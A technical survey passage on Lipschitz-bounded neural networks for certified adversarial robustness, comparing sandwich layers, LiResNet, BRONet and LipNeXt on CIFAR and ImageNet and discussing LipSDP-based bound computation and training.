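For the certified results, Wang and Manchester used last-layer normalization, which Singla, Singla and Feizi (2021) proposed in *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100*. A 1-Lipschitz network with orthogonal layers normally requires the rows of its last weight matrix, one per class, to have length 1 and be perpendicular to each other. With 100 classes, turning one row to recognize its class better can force changes in the other 99. Last-layer normalization scales each row to length 1 but lets it point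 in any direction. In the 2021 paper, this raised the clean accuracy of a 15-layer network on CIFAR-100 by 4.8 percentage points and its certified accuracy at radius 36/255 by 4.7.

A matrix whose rows each have norm 1 can have a spectral norm greater than 1. If all 100 rows were identical, it would be 10. The complete network can therefore exceed its nominal Lipschitz bound, and the usual radius $m/\sqrt2$ is no longer valid in general.

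The refined certificate of Tsuzuku and colleagues, which uses the bound of the network below the last layer, remains valid. If that part of the network is 1-Lipschitz, $F_j$ is the score of class $j$ and $w_j$ is its row in the last matrix, the prediction of the correct class $t$ cannot change within the radius

$$r=\min_{j\ne t}\frac{F_t(x)-F_j(x)}{\|w_t-w_j\|}.$$

The minimum runs over all rival classes because the runner-up may not be the one that limits the radius.

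For unit rows, the denominator depends only on the angle between them. A score gap of 0.5 gives a radius of 0.5 if the rows are 60 degrees apart, 0.354 at 90 degrees and 0.289 at 120 degrees. The usual formula gives 0.354 in all three cases, which is too large at 120 degrees and unnecessarily small at 60. Wang and Manchester write that they account for the last layer as Singla and colleagues do, so exceeding the nominal bound does not by itself invalidate their certified accuracies.

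### Certified accuracy

The networks with certified results also have more layers than those in the attack tests. They have six convolutional layers for CIFAR-100 and eight for Tiny-ImageNet, and they use $\gamma=1$ and unnormalized images. Wang and Manchester took the SLL figures from the SLL paper.

| Dataset | Network | Parameters | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
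| CIFAR-100 | SLL small | 41M | 44.9% | 34.7% | 26.8% | 20.9% |
| | SLL X-large | 236M | 46.5% | 36.5% | 28.4% | 22.7% |
| | Sandwich | 26M | 46.3% | 35.3% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | SLL small | 167M | 26.6% | 19.5% | 12.2% | 10.4% |
| | SLL X-large | 1.1B | 32.1% | 23.0% | 16.9% | 12.3% |
| | Sandwich | 39M | 33.4% | 24.7% | 18.1% | 13.4% |

The abstract states that sandwich layers outperform previous approaches "on both empirical and certified robust accuracy". The Tiny-ImageNet results support this, since the sandwich network beat an SLL network 28 times its size at every radius. But on CIFAR-100, the largest SLL network was better in every column, and even the small one was slightly better at radii 72/255 and 108/255. The small SLL network had more parameters than the sandwich network, so the results suggest that sandwich layers use parameters efficiently.

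The certified comparison is also narrower than the abstract suggests. SLL is the only competitor, and there are no certified results for CIFAR-10. The SLL figures predate a correction to the SLL paper's code, but the correction mostly lowered the accuracy of the largest SLL network on CIFAR-10, so it would probably not reverse the Tiny-ImageNet result. All these figures date from 2023. A later network built from BRO layers has a certified accuracy of 70.6% on CIFAR-10 at 36/255, according to *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025).

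The two sets of experiments used different setups, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the accuracy under attack a certificate would guarantee. On CIFAR-100, the large sandwich network had 48.5% accuracy under attack at 36/255, while the network in the other experiment had 35.3% certified accuracy. The second network's clean accuracy was also 11 percentage points lower, so much of the gap may come from the different setup.

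### Later comparisons

Prach and colleagues' 2024 comparison of seven layers did not include sandwich layers. Sandwich layers were the most accurate in Pauli and colleagues' MNIST tests, but Wang also co-authored that paper. Juston and colleagues' tests on tabular data provide independent support, since sandwich layers had the highest average certified accuracy at a perturbation radius of 72/255.

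Repeating these tests requires the layer's formula from Wang and Manchester's paper, because the table in Brau and colleagues' tutorial leaves out $\Psi$ and both factors of $\sqrt2$. The layer in the table, $A^\top\sigma(Bx+b)$, satisfies the bound but at least halves every distance, so eight in a row would shrink distances by a factor of at least 256.

Kuang and colleagues report less favourable results. They trained MNIST classifiers at ten Lipschitz bounds between 10 and 100 and compared the training loss. Their own method penalizes the product bound during training and replaces each activation with a cosine and a sine. They also applied the penalty to an ordinary ReLU network.

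| Lipschitz bound | Sandwich | CPL | SLL | AOL | ReLU with penalty | Cosine and sine with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $4.4\times10^{-4}$ | $3.1\times10^{-4}$ | $4.0\times10^{-4}$ | $1.7\times10^{-2}$ | $3.3\times10^{-3}$ | $5.5\times10^{-4}$ |
| 21.5 | $9.9\times10^{-6}$ | $1.3\times10^{-5}$ | $2.6\times10^{-5}$ | $2.1\times10^{-3}$ | $8.4\times10^{-5}$ | $9.0\times10^{-6}$ |
| 100 | $2.1\times10^{-8}$ | $2.9\times10^{-7}$ | $2.4\times10^{-6}$ | $5.5\times10^{-6}$ | $1.5\times10^{-8}$ | $8.4\times10^{-9}$ |

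Among the four layers with built-in bounds, sandwich layers had the lowest loss at the seven bounds from 21.5 upwards, and CPL had the lowest at the three smaller ones. At the three largest bounds, the ordinary ReLU network with the penalty had a slightly lower loss than sandwich layers. When the bound is large, training can apparently make the product bound tight enough that there is no benefit from the larger set of networks that LipSDP can certify. Test accuracy varied little, from 98.05% to 98.79% across all methods and bounds. Kuang and colleagues compared losses rather than certified accuracy.

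The second task was to compress MNIST images to between 8 and 128 numbers and reconstruct them, using networks with a Lipschitz bound of 1 in a learned norm. Sandwich layers had the highest reconstruction error at four of the five sizes. With 128 numbers, their error was 81% above that of principal component analysis (PCA), the best linear method, while CPL and SLL almost exactly matched PCA's error. This is probably because reconstruction requires a function close to the identity along the directions in which the images vary. CPL and SLL contain the identity as their skip connection, whereas a sandwich network with ReLU has to learn biases that keep the necessary neurons active.

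## LipNeXt and its predecessors: bounded networks on ImageNet

The largest images in Wang and Manchester's tests were the 64-by-64 photographs of Tiny-ImageNet. ImageNet classifiers usually take images of 224 by 224 pixels, about 12 times as many, and choose among 1,000 classes. In *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023) report that networks with Cayley, BCOP or SOC layers do not easily fit into memory at this size.

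LiResNet gave the first deterministic certificates on ImageNet. Earlier certificates at this scale came from randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. Those certificates hold only with high probability, and reducing the chance of error to 0.1% takes 100,000 forward passes per image. LiResNet can certify all 50,000 validation images in less than a minute.

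### LiResNet: a measured bound

LiResNet does not constrain its convolutions. During training, power iteration estimates each layer's spectral norm, and the loss includes the product of these norms. The certificate uses the trained network's product, so the architecture does not fix the bound in advance.

Skip connections were the main obstacle to making such networks deep. If $g$ has Lipschitz bound $L$, the triangle inequality gives a bound of $1+L$ for the residual block $x+g(x)$. This bound is exact only if some change in the input changes $g$'s output in the same direction and by $L$ times as much. For $g(x)=-x/2$, the inequality gives 1.5, but the true constant is 0.5.

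LiResNet avoids the problem by taking the activation out of the block, which becomes $x+W*x$ for a convolution kernel $W$. This sum is a single convolution, whose kernel is $W$ with 1 added to the central weight that connects each channel to itself. Power iteration can therefore estimate the norm of the whole block directly. A MaxMin activation follows each block.

Such a block can represent only what a plain convolution can. But when $W$ is small, all the block's singular values are close to 1, so gradients pass through many blocks without shrinking much. Hu, Zou and colleagues compared networks with 6, 12 and 18 blocks on CIFAR-100. As depth increased, certified accuracy at radius 36/255 rose from 37.2% to 38.0% with LiResNet and stayed near 33.5% with ordinary residual blocks. With plain convolutions, it fell from 36.5% to 35.0% at 12 layers, and the 18-layer network failed to train. LiResNet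 stopped improving at about 30 blocks.

For ImageNet, the first layer cuts the image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and turns each patch into 588 channels. The next 12 blocks work on a grid of 16 by 16 positions. The network reached 45.6% clean accuracy and 35.0% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255.

Larger numbers of classes also made certification harder. When Hu, Zou and colleagues trained on subsets of ImageNet and certified at radius 1, going from 100 to 1,000 classes lowered an ordinary network's accuracy by about 10%, and both the clean and certified accuracy of LiResNet by about 30%. They suggest that a certified classifier needs a wide margin between every pair of classes, which is harder to achieve with more classes.

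*A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) improved the network by making its dense layers orthogonal and adding eight more of them, each with 2,048 neurons. The method takes the Cholesky factorization $\theta^\top\theta=LL^\top$, with $L$ lower triangular, and uses $Q=\theta L^{-\top}$, whose columns are orthonormal because $Q^\top Q=L^{-1}LL^\top L^{-\top}=I$. The convolutions kept their measured norms. With generated training images, this version reached 49.0% clean and 38.3% certified accuracy.

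### BRONet: orthogonal convolutions in the Fourier domain

BRONet, which Lai, Huang and colleagues introduced in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, brings orthogonal convolutions to ImageNet. Each convolution applies the block reflector $I-2P$ separately at every frequency of the Fourier transform. The free matrix at each frequency has half as many columns as there are channels, so a layer with 588 channels only has to invert $294 \times 294$ matrices, which saves time and memory. In a comparison on CIFAR images, Lai and colleagues could use 12 BRO layers in the main part of a network, but only six Cayley layers or two LOT layers.

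On ImageNet, BRONet's Lipschitz bound is only partly built in. Eight of its convolutions are orthogonal, but the first layer and six others are ordinary convolutions whose norms are measured and penalized, as in LiResNet. Lai and colleagues found that more flexible early layers helped training.

They also added their improvements to LiResNet one at a time. In their setup, the original network had 35.3% certified accuracy at 36/255. A new loss function raised this to 36.6%, a norm-preserving pooling layer raised it to 37.1%, and the BRO layers, which are orthogonal convolutions, raised it to 37.6%. The loss function contributed 1.3 percentage points of the 2.3-point gain, and the BRO layers contributed 0.5.

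Neither LiResNet nor BRONet was well suited to further scaling. Large models usually train in low-precision formats such as bfloat16, which stores each number in 16 bits. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson found that LiResNet's values sometimes overflowed in bfloat16, so they had to train it in a 32-bit format. BRONet's Fourier transforms need complex numbers, for which the usual software has little low-precision support.

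### LipNeXt: training on the set of orthogonal matrices

LipNeXt's weight matrices are orthogonal at the start of training, and the optimizer keeps them orthogonal. The forward pass can use them directly, so LipNeXt uses neither power iteration nor Fourier transforms.

Let $X$ be an orthogonal weight matrix and $G$ the gradient of the loss with respect to $X$. An ordinary gradient step gives $X-\eta G=X(I-\eta B)$, where $B=X^\top G$ and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Split $B$ into a symmetric part $S$ and a skew-symmetric part $A$. Then

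$$(I-\eta B)^\top(I-\eta B)=I-2\eta S+\eta^2B^\top B.$$

For small steps, only $S$ changes the lengths of vectors, so the optimizer discards it and keeps

$$A=\tfrac12\big(X^\top G-G^\top X\big).$$

The step along $A$ would still change lengths slightly, through the term in $\eta^2$. The optimizer avoids this by multiplying with a matrix exponential, which is orthogonal, as in SOC:

$$X\ \leftarrow\ X\exp(-\eta A).$$

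In two dimensions, the update rotates $X$ by an angle proportional to $\eta$. The exponential has determinant 1, so no update can turn a rotation into a reflection.

An exact matrix exponential at every step would be expensive. SOC needs about a dozen terms of the series because it exponentiates the parameters themselves. LipNeXt exponentiates only the change made in one step, which is small when the learning rate is around $10^{-3}$. With $\Delta$ for the exponent and $\|\Delta\|_F$ for the square root of the sum of its squared entries, the optimizer uses

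$$\exp(\Delta)\approx\begin{cases}I+\Delta+\frac12\Delta^2 & \|\Delta\|_F<0.05\\[2pt] I+\Delta+\frac12\Delta^2+\frac16\Delta^3 & 0.05\le\|\Delta\|_F<0.25\\[2pt] I+\Delta+\frac12\Delta^2+\frac16\Delta^3+\frac1{24}\Delta^4 & 0.25\le\|\Delta\|_F<1,\end{cases}$$

and the full exponential for larger steps. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson put the extra work at no more than five matrix multiplications per update.

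The shortest series is not exactly orthogonal, since

$$\big(I-\Delta+\tfrac12\Delta^2\big)\big(I+\Delta+\tfrac12\Delta^2\big)=I+\tfrac14\Delta^4.$$

Below the threshold of 0.05, this stretches a vector by at most two parts in ten million, but it never shrinks one, so the errors add up over thousands of steps. At the end of each epoch, the optimizer therefore computes the singular value decomposition $X=U\Sigma V^\top$ and replaces $X$ with $UV^\top$, the nearest orthogonal matrix.

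LipNeXt also adapts Lookahead, which every $K$ steps moves the weights halfway back to where they were $K$ steps earlier. The average of two orthogonal matrices is generally not orthogonal. For example, the average of the identity and a quarter-turn shrinks every vector by a factor of $\sqrt2$. The optimizer therefore returns to the older matrix and multiplies it by the exponential of half the sum of the updates made since then.

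The step sizes come from a version of Adam, a standard optimizer that rescales each entry of the gradient by its recent size. The pseudocode in the LipNeXt paper applies Adam to $XA$ and takes the exponential of the result. This would not preserve orthogonality, because $XA$ is generally not skew-symmetric. For example, if $X$ is a quarter-turn in the plane, $XA$ is a multiple of the identity, and its exponential rescales every vector. The paper's general update formula includes the missing multiplication by $X^\top$, so reimplementations should follow that formula.

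### Shifts in place of convolutions

The optimizer works on square matrices, and Brau and colleagues know of no comparable update that acts directly on convolution kernels. LipNeXt therefore needs another way to combine information from neighbouring positions. It divides the channels into five groups, shifts one group each up, down, left and right by one position, and leaves the fifth in place. Values that leave one edge of the grid re-enter at the opposite edge, so the shift $\mathcal S$ only rearranges numbers and preserves the length of every vector exactly.

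Hu, Hu and Fredrikson justify the choice with a theorem about convolutions that process each channel separately. With circular padding, such a convolution preserves all distances if and only if its kernel has a single nonzero entry, equal to $1$ or $-1$. A convolution with this kernel shifts its input and may also change its sign.

Their proof of the "only if" part has a gap. It derives two conditions, that the squares of the kernel's entries add up to 1 and that the entries themselves add up to $1$ or $-1$, and concludes that only one entry can be nonzero. But the entries $\frac23,\frac23,-\frac13$ also satisfy both conditions. On a circular signal of length 3, they even give a counterexample to the theorem, since

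$$\frac13\begin{pmatrix}-1&2&2\\2&-1&2\\2&2&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

is orthogonal.

The theorem does hold for a $k$-by-$k$ kernel if the sides of the grid are at least $2k-1$ long, or five positions for a 3-by-3 kernel. A length-preserving convolution must have a kernel whose product with every shifted copy of itself sums to zero. Suppose the kernel has more than one nonzero entry, and a copy is shifted so that its last nonzero entry, reading row by row, lands on the first nonzero entry of the original. On a grid this large, no other nonzero entries overlap, so the sum is a single nonzero product, which violates the requirement. The kernel can therefore have only one nonzero entry.

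The theorem does not apply to convolutions that mix channels, and BCOP's orthogonal kernels have many nonzero entries. LipNeXt mixes channels as well, by placing orthogonal matrices around the shift. A block computes

$$Z=\sigma\big(MR^\top\mathcal S(R(X+p))+b\big),$$

where $X$ now stands for the block's input, and $M$ and $R$ are orthogonal matrices that act on the channels at each position. The matrix $R$ lets the network choose which combinations of channels to shift. The trainable values $p$ differ from position to position and tell the network where in the image it is. Adding them does not affect the Lipschitz bound. Although the paper calls the design convolution-free, each block is mathematically an orthogonal convolution that combines a position with its four neighbours, followed by an activation.

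The activation, β-Abs, takes the absolute value of a fraction $\beta$ of the channels and leaves the others unchanged. With one channel and $\beta=1$, it computes $|x|$. When placed between trainable orthogonal matrices, it is as expressive as MaxMin if $\beta=\frac12$. LipNeXt uses $\beta=\frac34$ by default.

After the last block, a pooling layer replaces the grid of values in each channel with its Euclidean length:

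$$y_c=\sqrt{\sum_{h,w}Z_{h,w,c}^2}.$$

The length of a vector changes by no more than the vector itself does, so this layer is also 1-Lipschitz. Averaging over the 256 positions of a 16-by-16 grid would shrink every change by a factor of at least 16.

The table shows how certified accuracy at 36/255 changes when Hu, Hu and Fredrikson alter one part of a LipNeXt network with 256 million parameters.

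| Change | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2% | 44.1% |
| No re-projection after each epoch | 72.3% | 43.3% |
| No Lookahead | 72.4% | 43.5% |
| No shifts | 53.6% | 32.0% |
| Shifts in all channels instead of a quarter | 67.4% | 39.1% |
| No position values | 72.1% | 43.2% |
| Zero padding instead of circular shifts | 72.6% | 43.7% |
| MaxMin instead of β-Abs | 72.7% | 43.5% |
| Absolute value in all channels | 72.5% | 43.2% |

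Only the shifts make a large difference. Shifting every channel also does considerable harm, perhaps because the network then loses information about where features were. The new activation gains about half a percentage point over MaxMin.

### Results on ImageNet

The largest LipNeXt networks have 32 blocks, each with two matrices. Across all blocks, these matrices contain about 1.07 billion parameters with 4,096 channels and about 2.15 billion with 5,792. The table gives certified accuracy at 36/255. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson measured training times on one machine with eight H100 processors, or converted them to that basis.

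| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Minutes per epoch | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51M | no | 5.3 | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| LiResNet with orthogonal dense layers | 83M | yes | not reported | 49.0% | 38.3% |
| BRONet | 86M | no | 10.5 | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet | 86M | yes | not reported | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 1B | no | 8.9 | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2B | no | 17.8 | 57.0% | 41.2% |

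The size of LiResNet is the figure in the LipNeXt paper, while the original LiResNet paper gives 86 million.

The billion-parameter LipNeXt trains faster per epoch than a BRONet less than a tenth of its size. Among networks trained without generated images, the largest LipNeXt leads BRONet by 7.7 percentage points in clean accuracy and 3.6 in certified accuracy.

When BRONet is trained with generated images, the largest LipNeXt still leads it by 4.7 points in clean accuracy but by only 0.5 in certified accuracy, with about 25 times as many parameters. The billion-parameter LipNeXt has slightly lower certified accuracy than BRONet. BRONet certifies 78% of the images it classifies correctly and the largest LipNeXt 72%, so much of LipNeXt's lead in clean accuracy comes from images it classifies correctly but with too small a margin to certify. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson did not train LipNeXt with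 generated images on ImageNet. Such images raised its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so the comparison may understate what the design can do.

The LipNeXt results for radius 1 come from separate networks trained with a larger target radius. The two-billion-parameter network reached 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy, and the smaller one reached 40.2% and 21.1%. LiResNet reached 18.8% and 14.2%, and there is no BRONet result at this radius. Training with the larger target radius lowers LipNeXt's clean accuracy by 16 points, from 57.0% to 41.0%, so no single network achieves both 57.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy at radius 1.

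Even radius 1 is small for images of this size. A perturbation of length 1, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour image, changes each value by about two-thirds of one brightness level out of 255. At radius 36/255, the change is about a tenth of a level.

LipNeXt is a layerwise design in which each layer is 1-Lipschitz on its own, without the matrix inequality that couples the layers in LipSDP. The ImageNet tables in the LipNeXt and BRONet papers include no network-level parameterization, and their results for sandwich layers go no further than Tiny-ImageNet. Memory is one likely reason. A sandwich convolution applies the Cayley transform to two matrices per frequency, and Lai and colleagues already had to halve the number of layers to fit ordinary Cayley convolutions into memory. It is therefore an open question whether the larger set of networks that LipSDP certifies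 would improve accuracy on ImageNet.

### Depth and width

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson studied scaling by training LipNeXt on 400 randomly chosen ImageNet classes and certifying it at radius 1. With 32 blocks, results improved steadily as the networks got wider.

| Channels | Clean | Certified at radius 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 40.5% | 22.9% |
| 1,456 | 43.5% | 24.5% |
| 2,048 | 45.8% | 26.2% |
| 2,896 | 48.5% | 28.2% |
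| 4,096 | 51.7% | 30.0% |

Doubling the width, which quadruples the number of parameters, raised certified accuracy by 3.3 points the first time and 3.8 points the second. On all 1,000 classes, going from one to two billion parameters added 1.3 points at radius 1.

The evidence on depth is less clear. With 2,048 channels, certified accuracy rose from 22.4% with 8 blocks to 26.2% with 32 and 26.9% with 64, then slipped to 26.8% with 128. Another experiment varied depth and width while keeping the number of parameters at one billion. Certified accuracy was 28.6% with 8 blocks, 30.0% with 32 and 28.9% with 128, and the paper concludes from this that 32 blocks are best.

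The network with 128 blocks and 2,048 channels appears in both experiments, with a certified accuracy of 26.8% in one and 28.9% in the other. The paper does not explain this difference, which is larger than the gap between the best and worst results at one billion parameters. If the higher figure is correct, certified accuracy was still rising with depth at 128 blocks. The conclusion that 32 blocks are best is also uncertain if two runs of the same network can differ this much.

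### Why attention is hard to bound

LipNeXt takes much of its layout from transformers, the architecture behind current language models, but omits attention, their central operation. Attention replaces each token (a word or image patch, represented as a vector) with a weighted average of all the tokens. The weights are computed from products between tokens, so the input determines both the weights and the values being averaged.

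This makes the Lipschitz constant infinite if the inputs are unbounded. Take three tokens with one number each, $\delta$, $t$ and $-t$, and set all trained weights to 1. The first output is

$$\frac{e^{\delta^2}\delta+e^{\delta t}t-e^{-\delta t}t}{e^{\delta^2}+e^{\delta t}+e^{-\delta t}}.$$

At $\delta=0$, its slope with respect to $\delta$ is $(1+2t^2)/3$, which is 67 for $t=10$ and 6,667 for $t=100$. The slope has no bound as $t$ grows. If $t$ is bounded, the slope is too, but its bound grows with the square of the bound on $t$.

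Layer normalization, another standard part of transformers, divides by the spread of a token's values and becomes arbitrarily steep as that spread approaches zero. Several replacements for standard attention and layer normalization have finite bounds. One form of attention computes its weights from squared distances between tokens instead of products, but Brau and colleagues note that its bound gets worse as the number of tokens grows.

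Lipschitz-bounded replacements for standard attention have had low certified accuracy. Hu, Zou and colleagues tried a 1-Lipschitz form of attention in a network comparable to LiResNet, and its certified accuracy at radius 36/255 was about 10 percentage points lower than LiResNet's on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Mixing weights that do not depend on the input did better than this attention but worse than LiResNet.

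Menon, Franco and Günnemann (2025), in *LipShiFT*, replaced attention with shifts much like those in LipNeXt. Without generated images, they report certified accuracies at 36/255 of 63.2% on CIFAR-10, 34.1% on CIFAR-100 and 28.1% on Tiny-ImageNet. On the same datasets, they list 33.1%, 9.1% and 2.3% for CertViT, an earlier transformer with distance-based attention.

The LipShiFT figures are not fully guaranteed. During training, the network uses dropout, which randomly switches off a share of the neurons. For certification, Menon and colleagues multiply the Lipschitz bound by one minus that share, a step they justify only empirically. Dropout is normally inactive when a finished network classifies images, so it does not make the network less sensitive. With a dropout rate of 10%, for example, this scaling would make every certified radius about 11% too large.

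Brau and colleagues wrote in 2026 that they knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

The difficulty is greater for language models. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) describes a transformer with 2 million parameters and a Lipschitz bound below 2 that reached 60% accuracy on Shakespeare's text. On internet text, a model with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 reached 21%. Matching the 39.4% accuracy of an ordinary baseline raised the bound to $10^{264}$, far too large to certify any prediction.

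## Building the bound in compared with certifying after training

Certifying a network after training leaves the training procedure unchanged. But ordinary training often produces a network so sensitive that even its exact Lipschitz constant would certify only tiny radii. A built-in bound restricts the weights from the start, and each certificate then takes a single forward pass.

| | Bound computed after training | Bound built into the weights |
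|---|---|---|
| Tightness | LipSDP never exceeds the product bound, but can exceed the true constant by any factor | Layerwise designs rely on the product bound; sandwich layers can produce every network that LipSDP certifies |
| Training cost | Same as ordinary training | Slightly higher with CPL, about three times as high with SOC, higher still with Cayley layers |
| Certification cost | Seconds to hours per network; local bounds need new computations for every image | One forward pass per image |
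| Largest networks | About 3,000 neurons in a single program; an 18-layer ImageNet network with an approximate solver, but with a bound above 50,000 | ImageNet classifiers with two billion parameters |
| Architectures | Most feedforward, convolutional and residual networks, including pooling and sorting layers | Only layers for which someone has found a construction |

To certify a prediction at a radius of 36/255, a network with Lipschitz bound $\gamma$ needs a margin of about $0.2\gamma$, so a margin of 0.2 is enough with a built-in bound of 1. In *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools*, Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2024) computed bounds for LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, after ordinary training on MNIST. Their semidefinite program lowered the bound from 424 to 202, which still requires a margin of about 40.

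### Running LipSDP on a network with a built-in bound

LipSDP can also certify a network that already has a built-in bound. The sandwich parameterization produces multipliers along with the weights, and these multipliers satisfy the LipSDP condition for the built-in bound $\gamma$. LipSDP searches over all multipliers, so its bound for a sandwich network is at most $\gamma$.

LipSDP's bound on a trained network can be smaller than the built-in bound $\gamma$, because training may produce weights for which a lower bound holds. In a sandwich network with one hidden neuron, the product of the two weights is $\gamma\sin(2\varphi)B_1$, and LipSDP returns its absolute value. If $\varphi$ is 30 degrees and $B_1=1$, the bound falls to $0.87\gamma$ and every certified radius grows by 15%. The tightness of Wang and Manchester's square-wave networks was at least 94%, meaning that a search found a sensitivity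 of at least 94% of the built-in bound. No valid bound can be lower than that sensitivity, so LipSDP could lower those bounds by at most 6%.

Layerwise ReLU networks can gain more from LipSDP. Syed and Hu (2025) point out in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* that a suitable multiple of the identity for each layer satisfies the LipSDP condition with the product bound. LipSDP's bound is therefore never looser than the product bound. For example, the network with input weights $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ and output weights $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ computes $|x|/2$. Its product bound is 1, while LipSDP gives the exact value, $\frac12$, which doubles the certified radii. In the square-wave test at $\gamma=1$, the AOL and orthogonal networks had a tightness of about 75%, so LipSDP could lower their bounds by up to about a quarter. It cannot lower the bounds of gradient-preserving networks.

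### Training under the matrix inequality

Some methods train the weights in the ordinary form while enforcing the LipSDP condition, which is linear in the weights when the multiplier $\Lambda$ is fixed. Pauli and colleagues used this linearity in their 2020 paper, which also showed that LipSDP's coupled multipliers are invalid. Their method keeps two copies of the weights. It reduces the classification loss on one copy, then solves a semidefinite program to update the other so that it satisfies the condition. A penalty pulls the two copies together. Only the copy from the semidefinite program has a guaranteed bound during training.

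One version of the method minimizes the bound instead of fixing it in advance. On MNIST images reduced to 14 by 14 pixels, a network with 50 hidden neurons trained this way reached 96.5% accuracy with a bound of 8.7. Ordinary training gave 96.7% accuracy and a bound of 96.6. A standard penalty on weight size gave a similar bound, 9.5, but only 90.6% accuracy.

Training time rose from 56 seconds to 43 minutes. In each round, reducing the loss took 365 seconds and solving the semidefinite program took 111 seconds. The program becomes the bottleneck in larger networks because the time to solve it grows roughly with the cube of the number of unknowns, which here include all the weights.

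Revay, Wang and Manchester used barrier functions instead. A typical barrier adds $-\log\det H$ to the loss, where $H$ is the LipSDP matrix. This term grows without limit as $H$ approaches the edge of the allowed set, so training stays inside the set if its steps are small enough. But computing the term's gradient requires inverting $H$, which has a row for every neuron in the network. This helps explain the bottleneck Wang and Manchester report near 1,000 neurons.

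ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025), in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, let the program choose the weights and the multiplier together. They first subtract the average slope from each activation function. For ReLU, this is the split into $\frac12v$ and $\frac12|v|$ that Combettes and Pesquet also used, and only the absolute value then counts as nonlinear. After a further change of variables, the matrix inequality is linear in all the unknowns.

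They call the result a convex training framework, but only the matrix inequality is convex. The classification loss and the equation linking the original weights to the new variables are nonconvex. They acknowledge that training may not find the global optimum. The algorithm also stops once the two sides of that equation agree to within a tolerance, so the final network needs a separate check.

On MNIST, their method reached a bound of 9.8 with 97.1% accuracy. In the same comparison, the 2020 method reached 13.2 with 96.3%, and a barrier method reached 16.9 with 97.2%.

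For larger networks, ul Abdeen and colleagues propose a variant that needs less computation and has a separate condition for each layer. They state as a theorem that the LipSDP bound then equals the product of the spectral norms. This is false in general. The layer conditions guarantee only the product bound, which can be larger than the LipSDP bound. For example, the two-neuron network for $|x|$ has a LipSDP bound of 1 and a product bound of 2.

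The variant also checks each condition only on a random subspace. With a random matrix $G$ that has few columns, it requires

$$G^\top(\tau I-W^\top W)G\succeq0$$

and takes $\sqrt\tau$ as the layer's norm. ul Abdeen and colleagues write that the resulting bound holds "with high probability". But consider a layer with 100 inputs that responds to a single direction and has norm 1. A random ten-dimensional subspace captures on average a tenth of that direction's squared length. The inequality can then hold with $\tau\approx0.1$, which would put the norm at only 0.32. In addition, $G$ stays the same throughout training, so the weights can grow in directions that the check misses. The method therefore does not provide a deterministic certificate.

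On an 18-layer ImageNet network, this variant reportedly gave a bound of 65,464 after 26 minutes. LipDiff, which turns LipSDP into an eigenvalue problem that gradient methods can solve, reportedly gave 52,546 after eight hours and used 117 GB of memory. Even if both numbers are valid bounds, certifying a radius of 36/255 with either one would require margins above 10,000.

### Splitting the semidefinite program by layer

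Other researchers kept training unchanged and reduced the computation needed for certification. Because the LipSDP matrix is block-tridiagonal, it is positive semidefinite exactly when it is a sum of positive semidefinite matrices that each cover two neighbouring blocks. Chordal decomposition uses this fact to replace one large matrix inequality with many small ones, without making the bound looser. This can greatly reduce computation because the amount needed to handle a matrix grows roughly with the cube of its size.

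Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer used control theory to derive an equivalent condition for fully connected networks. They treat the layers as successive time steps of a system and, like LipKernel, use a matrix $X_k$ to measure changes after layer $k$. Their method, GLipSDP, also covers convolutional, residual, pooling and sorting layers. They prove that for fully connected networks, using one condition per layer gives a bound as tight as LipSDP's. With convolutions, GLipSDP can give a looser bound than LipSDP, which treats each convolution as one huge matrix.

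On a network with two convolutional layers of eight channels, LipSDP took more than 5,000 times as long as GLipSDP. LipSDP ran out of memory on all the larger networks in that test, which had up to 16 layers. The next table shows results for complete classifiers, computed on a laptop. GLipSDP ran out of memory on the two networks marked with an asterisk, so Pauli and colleagues split each network into pieces and multiplied the pieces' bounds.

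| Network | Product bound | GLipSDP | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 424 | 202 | 126 s |
| MNIST, 2 convolutional and 2 dense layers | 16.1 | 7.0 | 909 s |
| MNIST, 18-layer dense residual network | 443,500 | 7,265 | 59 s |
| MNIST, 18-layer convolutional residual network | $7.8\times10^8$ | $3.6\times10^8$ | 98 s |
| MNIST, 4 convolutional and 3 dense layers* | $1.6\times10^7$ | $5.6\times10^5$ | 2,659 s |
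| CIFAR-10, LeNet-5 | 4,876 | 3,183 | 152 s |
| CIFAR-10, 6 convolutional and 2 dense layers* | $1.7\times10^7$ | $1.2\times10^7$ | 8,729 s |

The bounds improve by factors of 1.4 to 61, but most are still far too large to be useful. For the convolutional residual network, applying LipSDP to separate pieces gave a bound of $9.8\times10^7$, lower than GLipSDP's, but took 21.5 hours.

GLipSDP scales better with depth than with width. Each $X_k$ is an unknown symmetric matrix, with 1,830 free entries for a layer of 60 neurons and about 500,000 for a layer of 1,000.

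### Choosing the multipliers one layer at a time

ECLipsE avoids these extra unknowns. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, describe this earlier method of theirs and extend it. It starts with $M_0=I$ and works through the hidden layers with

$$M_{k+1}=2\Lambda_k-\Lambda_kW_kM_k^{-1}W_k^\top\Lambda_k.$$

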